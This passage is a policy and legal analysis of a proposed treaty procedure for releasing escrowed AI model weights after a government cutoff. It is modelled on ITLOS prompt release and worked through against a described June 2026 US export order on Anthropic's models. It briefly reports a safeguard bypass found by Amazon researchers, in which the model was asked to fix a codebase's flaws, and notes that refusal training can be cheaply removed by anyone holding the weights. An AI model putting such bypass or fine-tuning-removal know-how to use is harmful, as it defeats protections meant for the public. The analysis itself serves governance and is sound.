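This record is worse than that of prompt release, where the longest known delay is the *Saiga*'s, at 80 days after the guarantee. The breadth of Article 290 may be the reason, since a State is more likely to resist an order when it can argue that the court had no authority to make it. Russia argued this in both of its cases.

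But the *ARA Libertad* case had perhaps the weakest basis for jurisdiction of the four, and Ghana still obeyed within a week. Russia is the most useful comparison because it lost under both procedures. It freed the *Hoshinmaru* the day after the owner paid the bond, in a routine fisheries case where it had already set a bond itself. It kept the *Arctic Sunrise* for half a year after the bond arrived, in a dispute about its authority over Arctic oil. The *Saiga* fits the same pattern, since Guinea denied any duty to release the ship and was slow to do so.

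The difference is probably mostly due to the harder cases going to Article 290. That article's breadth still matters indirectly, because a procedure open to every kind of dispute will attract those in which a government cares more about winning than about the ship. Article 292 avoided many of these disputes because it covers so little. A release procedure for model weights could not exclude them by being narrow, since a cutoff serious enough to bring a State to court would usually be a hard case.

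## What a ruling on escrowed weights would have to decide

No court has had to rule on escrowed weights, because no States appear to have put any into escrow. No such arrangement between governments appears in news coverage up to early December 2026. The closest published ideas are about other problems.

Patell and Guest want to make an American promise believable. The United States would deposit money, assets or computing power with a third party, and would lose the deposit if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They see three difficulties:

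- If the deposit goes back on a fixed date, the United States could wait for that date and then break its promise. One answer is to deposit AI chips in a country where it has little control. It could go on using them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its word.
- It is hard to set the amount. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer.
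- A State with powerful AI might take the deposit back by force, so the holder would have to destroy it quickly.

Weight escrow largely avoids the first two problems. The supplier keeps its own copy of the model and can leave the escrowed copy where it is, and that copy is what the user State would need. The third problem is worse for weights, because destroying the escrowed copy would complete the user State's cutoff, whereas destroying the chips would punish the United States.

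The supplier could instead send the weights in advance to licensed bodies in partner States. Those States would already have the model and so need no ruling, but the supplier would risk a leak in each of them from the first day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* noted in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. A custodian would have to protect the weights better than AI companies did then.

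### The cutoff of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) says that the European Union's cybersecurity agency and NATO got access to Mythos 5 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic's stated release date, so they may have started with an earlier version.

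Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the US Treasury Secretary, and the government acted within about a day, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners'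 route to America's top AI models* says the order was probably the first export control aimed at particular AI models.

The administration cited national security and feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that the technique for getting past the safeguards was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It also reported that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of them, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

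The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered all foreigners. It also questions whether a foreigner who sends a prompt to an American server and gets an answer has received an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government over the order on 23 June.

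Allied governments treated the order as a warning about dependence on American AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the reaction "strictly nationalist" (SecurityWeek, *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate*). At the G7 summit of 15–17 June, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, a way around the restrictions. Macron argued there that nobody would buy American AI that might shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

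The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the controls stayed in place for everyone else, and for Fable 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to new models. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the foreign partners in Project Glasswing.

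The controls lasted 18 days, while the Tribunal's fastest prompt release judgments took 21 days. A user State could not have counted on the cutoff being that short, because the letter applied "until further notice".

### Proving the loss

A detained ship is easy to find, so its flag State rarely has to prove that the ship is in port. The June cutoff was just as easy to establish, because the supplier announced it.

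A partial loss would be harder to prove. When Fable 5 came back, its new filter blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests. Anthropic disclosed this and tells users when it happens. A supplier that wanted to withdraw a model quietly could tighten such filters much further and still call the service available. The judges would need an agreed measure of the loss, such as the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model still completes.

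The judges would also have to decide more than whether access had ended. If a release trigger requires a *wrongful* cutoff, they must decide whether the cutoff was lawful, and can no longer avoid the merits, which is what lets the Tribunal rule in a month. With a trigger based on loss of access and a short list of excuses, the argument in June would have been only about the national security excuse.

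### A company that supplies and a government that forbids

A State that detains a ship can also release it. But in June 2026 Anthropic had the weights, while the US government had the power to forbid access to them. Anthropic could not have obeyed a ruling in favour of a foreign user without breaking that government's order. If the escrow agreement were only a contract with the company, the company could answer that its own government had stopped it from performing the contract.

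The government therefore has to be a party and agree before the dispute. American export law makes this hard to avoid. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, using a model remotely probably does not count as an export, but access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology under the same rules. Depositing the weights with a foreign custodian would then probably be an export, and handing them over to the user State later would probably be a re-export. A letter worded like the one of 12 June would forbid both. The government would have a stronger legal case against an escrow than it had against ordinary access.

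The judges also could not assume that a supplier would say freely what it thought of its government's reasons. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order and called it a misunderstanding, so its evidence might have helped a foreign applicant. But it also had federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale.

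### What a mistaken release would cost

A ship that leaves port on a bond can be arrested again, as the *Camouco* was in 2003, and if it never comes back, the detaining State still has the bond. A user State that has received model weights can copy them in secret, so if a court ordered it to delete them, nobody could be sure that it had deleted every copy. If the weights leaked to the public, the loss would be complete. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

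The user State might also receive more than it had lost, whereas a shipowner gets back the same ship. A State cut off from Fable 5 would have lost access to a model that Anthropic monitored and surrounded with filters, which are separate, smaller AI systems. The weights would give it the underlying model, which Mythos 5 also uses, without the monitoring or filters. Anthropic had trained that model to refuse some dangerous requests, but Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo that kind of training. The State would therefore have something close to an unrestricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

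Money would cover little of the harm from a leak. The largest security in any of the Tribunal's release orders was US$14 million, for the *San Padre Pio*. Investors valued Anthropic at US$965 billion in May 2026, and although that is the price of a whole company, it suggests what a supplier might claim for the weights of its best model. Even a very large security would go to the supplier and would not compensate a hospital whose network somebody attacked with a leaked copy.

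A mistaken refusal is also hard to repair with money, but here the reason is that the harm it caused can be hard to prove. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The model, Fable 5, had been out for only three days, so those pilots cannot have got far. After a longer period of use, a State could add up its lost working time much as the *Heroic Idun*'s owners added up lost hire. But if attackers broke into a power grid through a flaw that the model might have found, the State would struggle to prove that the cutoff caused the damage. The Marshall Islands failed on a similar point over the *Heroic Idun*'s time in Nigeria.

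### How long the model is worth having

A tanker held in port for a month keeps nearly all its value, although its owner loses the month's income. A leading AI model keeps its lead only until others catch up. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). On that estimate, a one-month procedure would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the time in which an escrowed model offers a State something it cannot get for free.

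Delay also reduces the supplier's risk from a mistaken release. Once a comparable model is public, a leaked copy gives attackers little that they could not download. This risk may fall faster than the State's need for the model, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and a NATO government might refuse to use one on its networks while criminals would use it.

### Claims of national security

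Detaining States have sometimes called a dispute a military matter, and the Tribunal has examined what happened instead of accepting the label. Judges could do the same with a cutoff, as far as the evidence allowed. In June, much of the evidence was technical and could be tested. Judges could have asked independent experts to give the Amazon prompts to other models and report whether Fable 5 did anything unusual. Anthropic ran this comparison and reached an answer within the 18 days.

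They would also need a standard for what counts as a serious flaw. Anthropic has proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a way around a model's safeguards on

- how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already available;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily somebody else could find it.

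According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these. Judges might reasonably hesitate to use a scale that the suppliers wrote, but no government has published a better one.

The government might never disclose some of its reasons to the court. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the US executive order of 2 June gives the government voluntary early access to new models above a classified threshold. The administration later adopted a wider framework for AI models but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, says it is unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A State negotiating an escrow agreement therefore could not be sure that American policy permitted the deposit.

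A court might also suspect a pretext. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, in a dispute over restrictions that the company wanted on the use of its models, and Rasser acknowledges that some people would call the June order retaliation. He objects that the United States has no trusted process for testing such claims, whatever the motive. Judge Mensah's test for a pretext in the *Saiga* case was a plain conflict with the facts or clear evidence of bad faith. The order of 12 June would probably have survived that test, because Amazon's finding was real even if the government overrated it. A user State that wanted more protection would need judges with the power to consider whether the danger justified a complete cutoff.

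### How sure the judges should be

In prompt release cases, the Tribunal frees a ship on a claim that is merely plausible. Whether judges should apply the same standard to escrowed weights depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence the judges have, that the cutoff was wrongful, *R* the harm of a mistaken release, and *D* the harm of a mistaken refusal.

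If the judges order release, they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*R*. If they refuse, the expected harm is *pD*. Release is the better choice when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as *p* > *R*/(*R* + *D*).

The numbers in this table are made up for illustration. The last two columns assume a plausible but rather weak claim, with a 30% chance that the cutoff was wrongful.

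| | *R* | *D* | Release if *p* is above | Expected harm of release | Expected harm of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken refusal is worse | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| A mistaken release is worse | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.3 |

The same weak claim is enough to justify release in the first row but far from enough in the second. Most ship cases resemble the first row. If the judges release a ship by mistake, the bond covers much of the detaining State's loss, so *R* is small, while a mistaken refusal leaves a crew stranded and a ship idle. The Tribunal has never put a number on its test, but a low threshold makes sense when the losses are this unequal.

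A State demanding the weights of Fable 5 on 13 June would have been closer to the second row. It had used the model for three days, so it had little to lose, and the weights could have permanently given it a powerful hacking tool. A State that had run its hospitals or network defences on a model for a year would have a much larger *D*. If the model was also old enough to have public equivalents, *R* would be small, and a plausible claim might again be enough.

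The formula assumes that a correct release does no harm. This is nearly true of ships but may be false of weights, because a copy can leak even from a State that was entitled to it. Call the expected harm from a correct release *H*. It reduces what the State gains from that release, so *D* in the formula becomes *D* − *H*. With *R* = 3 and *D* = 4, an *H* of 3 raises the threshold from about 0.43 to 0.75. Once *H* is as large as *D*, the judges should refuse release even if they are certain that the cutoff was wrongful.

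A threshold near 0.9 would make the escrow almost useless against the cutoffs that States fear most. The applicant would have to show within a month that a foreign government's security claim was very probably unfounded, while that government held the evidence. The judges could count the government's silence against it, as the Tribunal did when Guinea-Bissau ignored the offer for the *Juno Trader*. That would raise *p* but would not reduce *R* or *H*. To do that, the custodian would have to run the model for the user State without handing over the weights.

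## A release procedure for weights, worked through by date

If a custodian can run a model for a user State without handing over the weights, judges can order that as a milder alternative to release. Suppose several user States and a supplier's government include this option in a treaty, and the supplier signs a matching escrow contract. Much of Article 292 would carry over, but the negotiators would have to make some choices that the drafters of the Convention did not face.

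### The parts of the procedure

Each government would consent to all future cases when it ratified the treaty, as States do with prompt release. The supplier's government would therefore give up part of its control over exports before it knows what the next model can do. It would probably insist on a right to leave the treaty, and requiring a year's notice would stop it from leaving in the middle of a dispute.

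A separate panel makes more sense than the Tribunal for these cases, because the Tribunal's judges specialize in the law of the sea, and the twelve treaties that the ITLOS guide to proceedings lists as giving it jurisdiction all concern the sea. The treaty could still send cases to the Tribunal through one of the guide's model clauses, which the United States could accept without joining the Convention. If the treaty uses a separate panel, its members should be in office before any cutoff, because appointing them can be slow. Under the guide's model clause for a special chamber, the parties have 60 days to agree on its members before either can ask the Tribunal's President to choose them, which is twice as long as a whole prompt release case.

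The panel would need only five members and two alternates, like the Tribunal's Chamber of Summary Procedure. Two technical assessors would sit with them without a vote and test the model. Article 289 of the Convention already lets a court seat non-voting scientific experts. Independent assessors would be hard to find, because many people who know frontier models well work for the companies that build them. The panel might also cost a lot for very few cases, since the Tribunal has received only ten prompt release applications in thirty years.

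The user State would be the main applicant, but it could authorise others in advance, as flag States can. Its health service or grid operator could then file on the day of a cutoff without waiting for a minister. Several applicants might file over the same cutoff, so the panel would need to join their cases. Only the State should receive weights, because only the State can make treaty promises about them.

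The release trigger has to be a fact that the panel can check within hours. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, uses such a trigger in its contracts with the registries that run endings such as .com. Under a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Emergency Thresholds*, ICANN may move a registry to another operator if the service that looks up names is down for a total of four hours in a week. Another clause on Law Insider sets an alert at 24 minutes, a tenth of that limit, after which ICANN works with the registry to try to fix the problem.

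For AI models, the trigger could be 48 hours without access in any seven days, with an alert after about five hours. Test accounts in the user State would show whether the limit had passed. A supplier could evade any fixed limit by staying just below it, in this case by switching the model off for 47 hours a week. The clock should also measure access only for the applicant's own users. Axios reported that the letter of 26 June freed Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, which would not have helped a State whose users were not on the list.

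The treaty would then list the excuses: unpaid bills, a serious breach of the terms of use, a technical failure under repair, and a specific security danger. Whenever the panel accepts the security excuse, it should set an end date, since the June letter didn't give one.

A government might stay away from the hearing, as Russia did twice. Article 28 of the Tribunal's Statute lets the judges continue without an absent party if they are satisfied that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. The panel could adopt the same rule and add that an excuse counts only if somebody supports it with evidence. Otherwise a government could win just by saying "national security". The panel still risks hearing only one side, especially if the supplier is afraid to speak. According to News Times, the June letter threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. The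 applicant should therefore have to disclose facts that hurt its own case, and the government should be able to show secret evidence to the assessors alone.

The custodian would act only on a certified ruling, as the Tribunal's Registrar does with a security. It would check that the ruling was genuine but not whether the panel was right. Governments would then have less reason to lobby the custodian, but one forged ruling could release the weights permanently. Splitting control would reduce that risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which encrypted weights cannot be used until a third party grants the key. The custodian could hold the encrypted files while the panel controlled the key.

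The escrowed copy also has to be current. ICANN's (2026) contract for the .web domain requires the registry to send data to an independent escrow agent daily, with a full copy each Sunday. Models change less often, so the supplier could deposit each new version on the day it goes on sale. Notice of a dispute would freeze that copy, a protection that the owners of the *Tomimaru* and the *Heroic Idun* lacked.

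### Article 292's limits applied to June 2026

The cutoff began on Friday 12 June 2026. Under Article 292, a user State could have applied after ten days, on Monday 22 June. ITLOS counts the 15 days for the hearing from the next working day, so the hearing would have opened by 7 July. With one day for each side, it would have closed by 8 July, and the judgment would have been due by 22 July. In the *Saiga* and *Camouco* cases, the judges ruled 21 days after the application, which here would have been 13 July.

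The real cutoff ended before either date. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, a week before the hearing had to open, and users had Fable 5 back the next day. A procedure copied from Article 292 would therefore have helped a user State only in a longer cutoff, though the fixed hearing date might have given it some bargaining power in June.

A shorter version could produce a ruling two weeks after the cutoff.

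| Step | Article 292's limits | Shorter version | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 12 June | 12 June | – |
| Application | 22 June (10 days) | 14 June (2 days) | 8 |
| Response | 3 July (11 days) | 18 June (4 days) | 7 |
| Hearing opens | 7 July (4 days) | 22 June (4 days) | 0 |
| Hearing closes | 8 July (1 day) | 22 June (same day) | 1 |
| Ruling | 22 July (14 days) | 26 June (4 days) | 10 |
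| **Total** | **40 days** | **14 days** | **26** |

Cutting the wait before the application from ten days to two leaves less time to negotiate, so some States would file over disputes that were about to end anyway. This is a small drawback, because the two sides can keep negotiating after the application and the applicant can withdraw it.

The shorter response deadline is harder on the respondent. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told a congressional committee that the June order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. A government that acts this quickly may have no file to send four days later. It is fair to expect a government to have reasons before it cuts off a whole country, but its evidence may still be incomplete. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's finding with the government and other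 partners.

In the shorter version, the assessors would report on 20 June, six days after the application. That should be enough time to run Amazon's prompts on a few weaker models and compare the answers, if the government or Amazon shared the prompts, but probably not enough to test a new safeguard.

The four days between the response and the hearing stay as they are. The applicant needs them to study the other side's case, and both sides would use the last two days to read the assessors' report.

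A one-day hearing gives each side about three hours. The panel would hear one or two witnesses at most, and would rely more on its assessors because the parties would have little time to challenge them.

The panel would save the most time on the judgment. Five people can agree on a text faster than 21, and the panel could announce its decision on 26 June and publish full reasons later. But judges sometimes discover while writing their reasons that a conclusion doesn't hold, and the supplier would already have acted on the order by then.

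All these savings increase the chance of a mistake. That is acceptable if the panel's first order is one that it can reverse.

### Hosted access before weights

The ruling of 26 June would therefore order the supplier only to restore hosted access, meaning use of the model on the supplier's own computers. The supplier would have three days, until 29 June. If it had not restored access by then, the assessors would confirm this and the panel would certify the failure by 1 July. The custodian would act only after that certification.

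The procedure restores hosted access before it releases weights because a supplier can end hosted access again if the panel was wrong. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do only while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, update safeguards, investigate abuse and revoke access. Under the error-cost formula, a plausible claim can be enough to restore access, since a mistaken order does little harm. The panel should demand much stronger proof before it releases weights.

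The supplier's government would also have a weaker legal objection to hosted access than to a release of weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not clearly have that power yet.

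On the actual dates, no State would have received weights, because access returned on 1 July, hours before they would have been released. The panel should be able to grant a short extension when a supplier is about to settle with its government.

A government could restore access for a week, let the case lapse, and then cut access off again. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again after it lifted the controls. The panel's order should therefore stay in force until a ruling on the merits, and any second cutoff before then should go straight to the custodian.

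A more basic problem with using release as the penalty for disobedience is that the threat may not be credible. If the risk of leaks means that even a justified release would do more harm than good, a sensible panel would never order it. The supplier's government would know this and could ignore the first order. The panel needs a threat it would carry out, and the obvious one is to let the custodian run the model.

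Under another contract clause on Law Insider, ICANN can similarly appoint an emergency interim operator to keep the service going when a registry fails. A weight custodian could likewise open its own hosted service for the user State on 1 July, and hand over the weights only if it could not run them or somebody stopped it. It would need enough chips to serve a whole country at short notice, and keeping them idle would be expensive.

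The software for this partly exists. Confidential computing keeps data and model weights encrypted in a sealed part of a processor, so even the machine's owner cannot read them. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), this lets suppliers run closed models on hardware they do not own while keeping control of the weights, but the gap between demonstrations and working systems is substantial.

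Several States could also host a model jointly. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a method in which each participant holds only part of the model. The parts change over time, so pieces collected at different moments do not fit together. If that worked for a frontier model, no single government could take the whole model, though one that withdrew its computers might interrupt the service for everyone.

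### What could replace the security

Because a supplier of weights mostly fears copying and misuse, the panel would need to combine several protections.

*Money* can cover lost subscriptions and the custodian's costs, but no realistic sum would cover a leak. The treaty could set the amount by a formula, such as a year of the user State's payments for the model. Patell and Guest suggest in a related context that a deposit could grow over time, so that it remains significant as AI makes countries richer.

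*Limits on use* could restrict the model to hospitals and network defence, and forbid copying or retraining. Promises like these have a poor record. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly put to military use although the licence prohibited it, and concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public. A State that signs a treaty is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous downloader. But the supplier would first have to discover the breach, and an intelligence agency using the model in secret would try not to leave evidence.

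*Secure premises* are meant to make copying physically difficult. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the highest of RAND's five security levels, puts weights in isolated networks, each within a single building and with a cap on outgoing data. Users could get answers out, but not the weights, because those files are very large. Commercial practice is moving in a similar direction. According to *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), Microsoft already offers European customers AI models that run on the customers' own machines with no outside connection.

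The premises would be hard to secure against the State that uses them. Its police could enter premises on its own territory, and premises elsewhere would again leave it dependent on another government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protection against the most capable States could take many years to develop. Secure premises also would not stop the authorised user from asking the model for help with an attack, unless the custodian ran filters and kept logs.

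The best available combination is probably a modest deposit, a short list of permitted uses, and a custodian outside the user State to run the model and check the logs. Each covers something the others miss. After a full release, only the deposit and the user State's promises would remain, which is another reason to put release last.

### If the supplier's government blocks the custodian

A government could try to stop the custodian with a letter in the same wording it used against Anthropic. If the custodian is in Switzerland, the letter could forbid it to send the weights to the user State, or even to hand them over to that State's embassy in Bern. The custodian might be beyond the reach of American police, but it may have American staff, a dollar account or suppliers who fear penalties.

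Private arrangements show that such a protection can easily fail to cover the case it is meant for. In 2025 Microsoft promised to keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and to let European partners use them if a court made it suspend services, according to The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans*. A minister issued the order of 12 June, so a promise that depended on a court order would not have covered it. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel's progress report a year later does not mention the Swiss copies, but it does say that Microsoft has made a binding promise to European governments to fight any suspension order in court. The cutoff may end before such a lawsuit does.

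The custodian's own contract could also undermine the release procedure. Under ICANN's .web agreement, ICANN will respect orders from any competent court, and doing so is not a breach. An ordinary company could hardly promise anything else. A weight custodian with the same clause would have to halt a release as soon as a court in the supplier's country ordered it to.

The treaty would need to answer each of these risks:

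- The supplier's government grants an export licence at the time of the deposit, covering any later release under a ruling, and gives up the right to revoke it for that copy.
- The custodian is an international body with legal immunity in its host country, its own funds and no staff whom the supplier's government can prosecute.
- Five States each hold a part of the decryption key, and any three parts are enough to open the files once the panel has ruled.

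With these protections, the custodian could probably carry out a ruling even if the supplier's government broke the treaty and objected. But it could do so only once, because the government could then stop all later deposits, leaving the user State with an increasingly outdated model. The user State might also lose chips, cloud services and other software from the same country, which could hurt it more than the original cutoff.

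The government would see this before signing. The better the treaty protects the custodian, the less control the government keeps over the copy, and the less likely it is to allow the deposit. It might accept a custodian that can only run the model, or a deposit of models that are already several months old. Either would give a user State less protection, but the government would be more likely to agree to it.

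### If the applicant provokes the cutoff

A shipowner gains nothing by having a ship arrested, because the owner can at best get the same ship back. But a State that has only hosted access could gain a great deal from a cutoff if the remedy were the weights. It could provoke one by not paying, letting its hackers use the model against the rules, or reselling access to a country under sanctions. Once the supplier had suspended the account and the 48 hours had passed, the State could apply for the weights.

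A simple factual trigger makes this easier because it depends on whether access ended, not why, although the listed excuses make some of the reasons relevant again. A supplier that hosts the model has payment records and logs of misuse, and the assessors could check a sample in the six days before their report. Logs are easier to test than a secret security claim, but the supplier wrote them, and the applicant may have used private accounts to hide its part in the misuse.

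Staged relief protects the supplier better than any excuse does. A winning applicant first regains the hosted access it had before it provoked the cutoff. It can reach the later stages only if the supplier or the supplier's government disobeys the panel, which the applicant can't cause alone. It might still try to fake disobedience, for example by blocking the restored service at its own border and reporting an outage. The assessors should therefore test access from accounts and connections that the applicant does not control.

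Collusion is harder to prevent. A supplier might want to sell its weights to a State despite its own government's export ban. The supplier could cut off the State's access, lose the case and ignore the order until the custodian handed over the weights. To prevent this, the supplier's government would have to restore access itself or ask the panel to let the custodian run the model. The treaty should therefore give that government notice of every application and a right to take part, even when the dispute appears to be only between the supplier and its customer.
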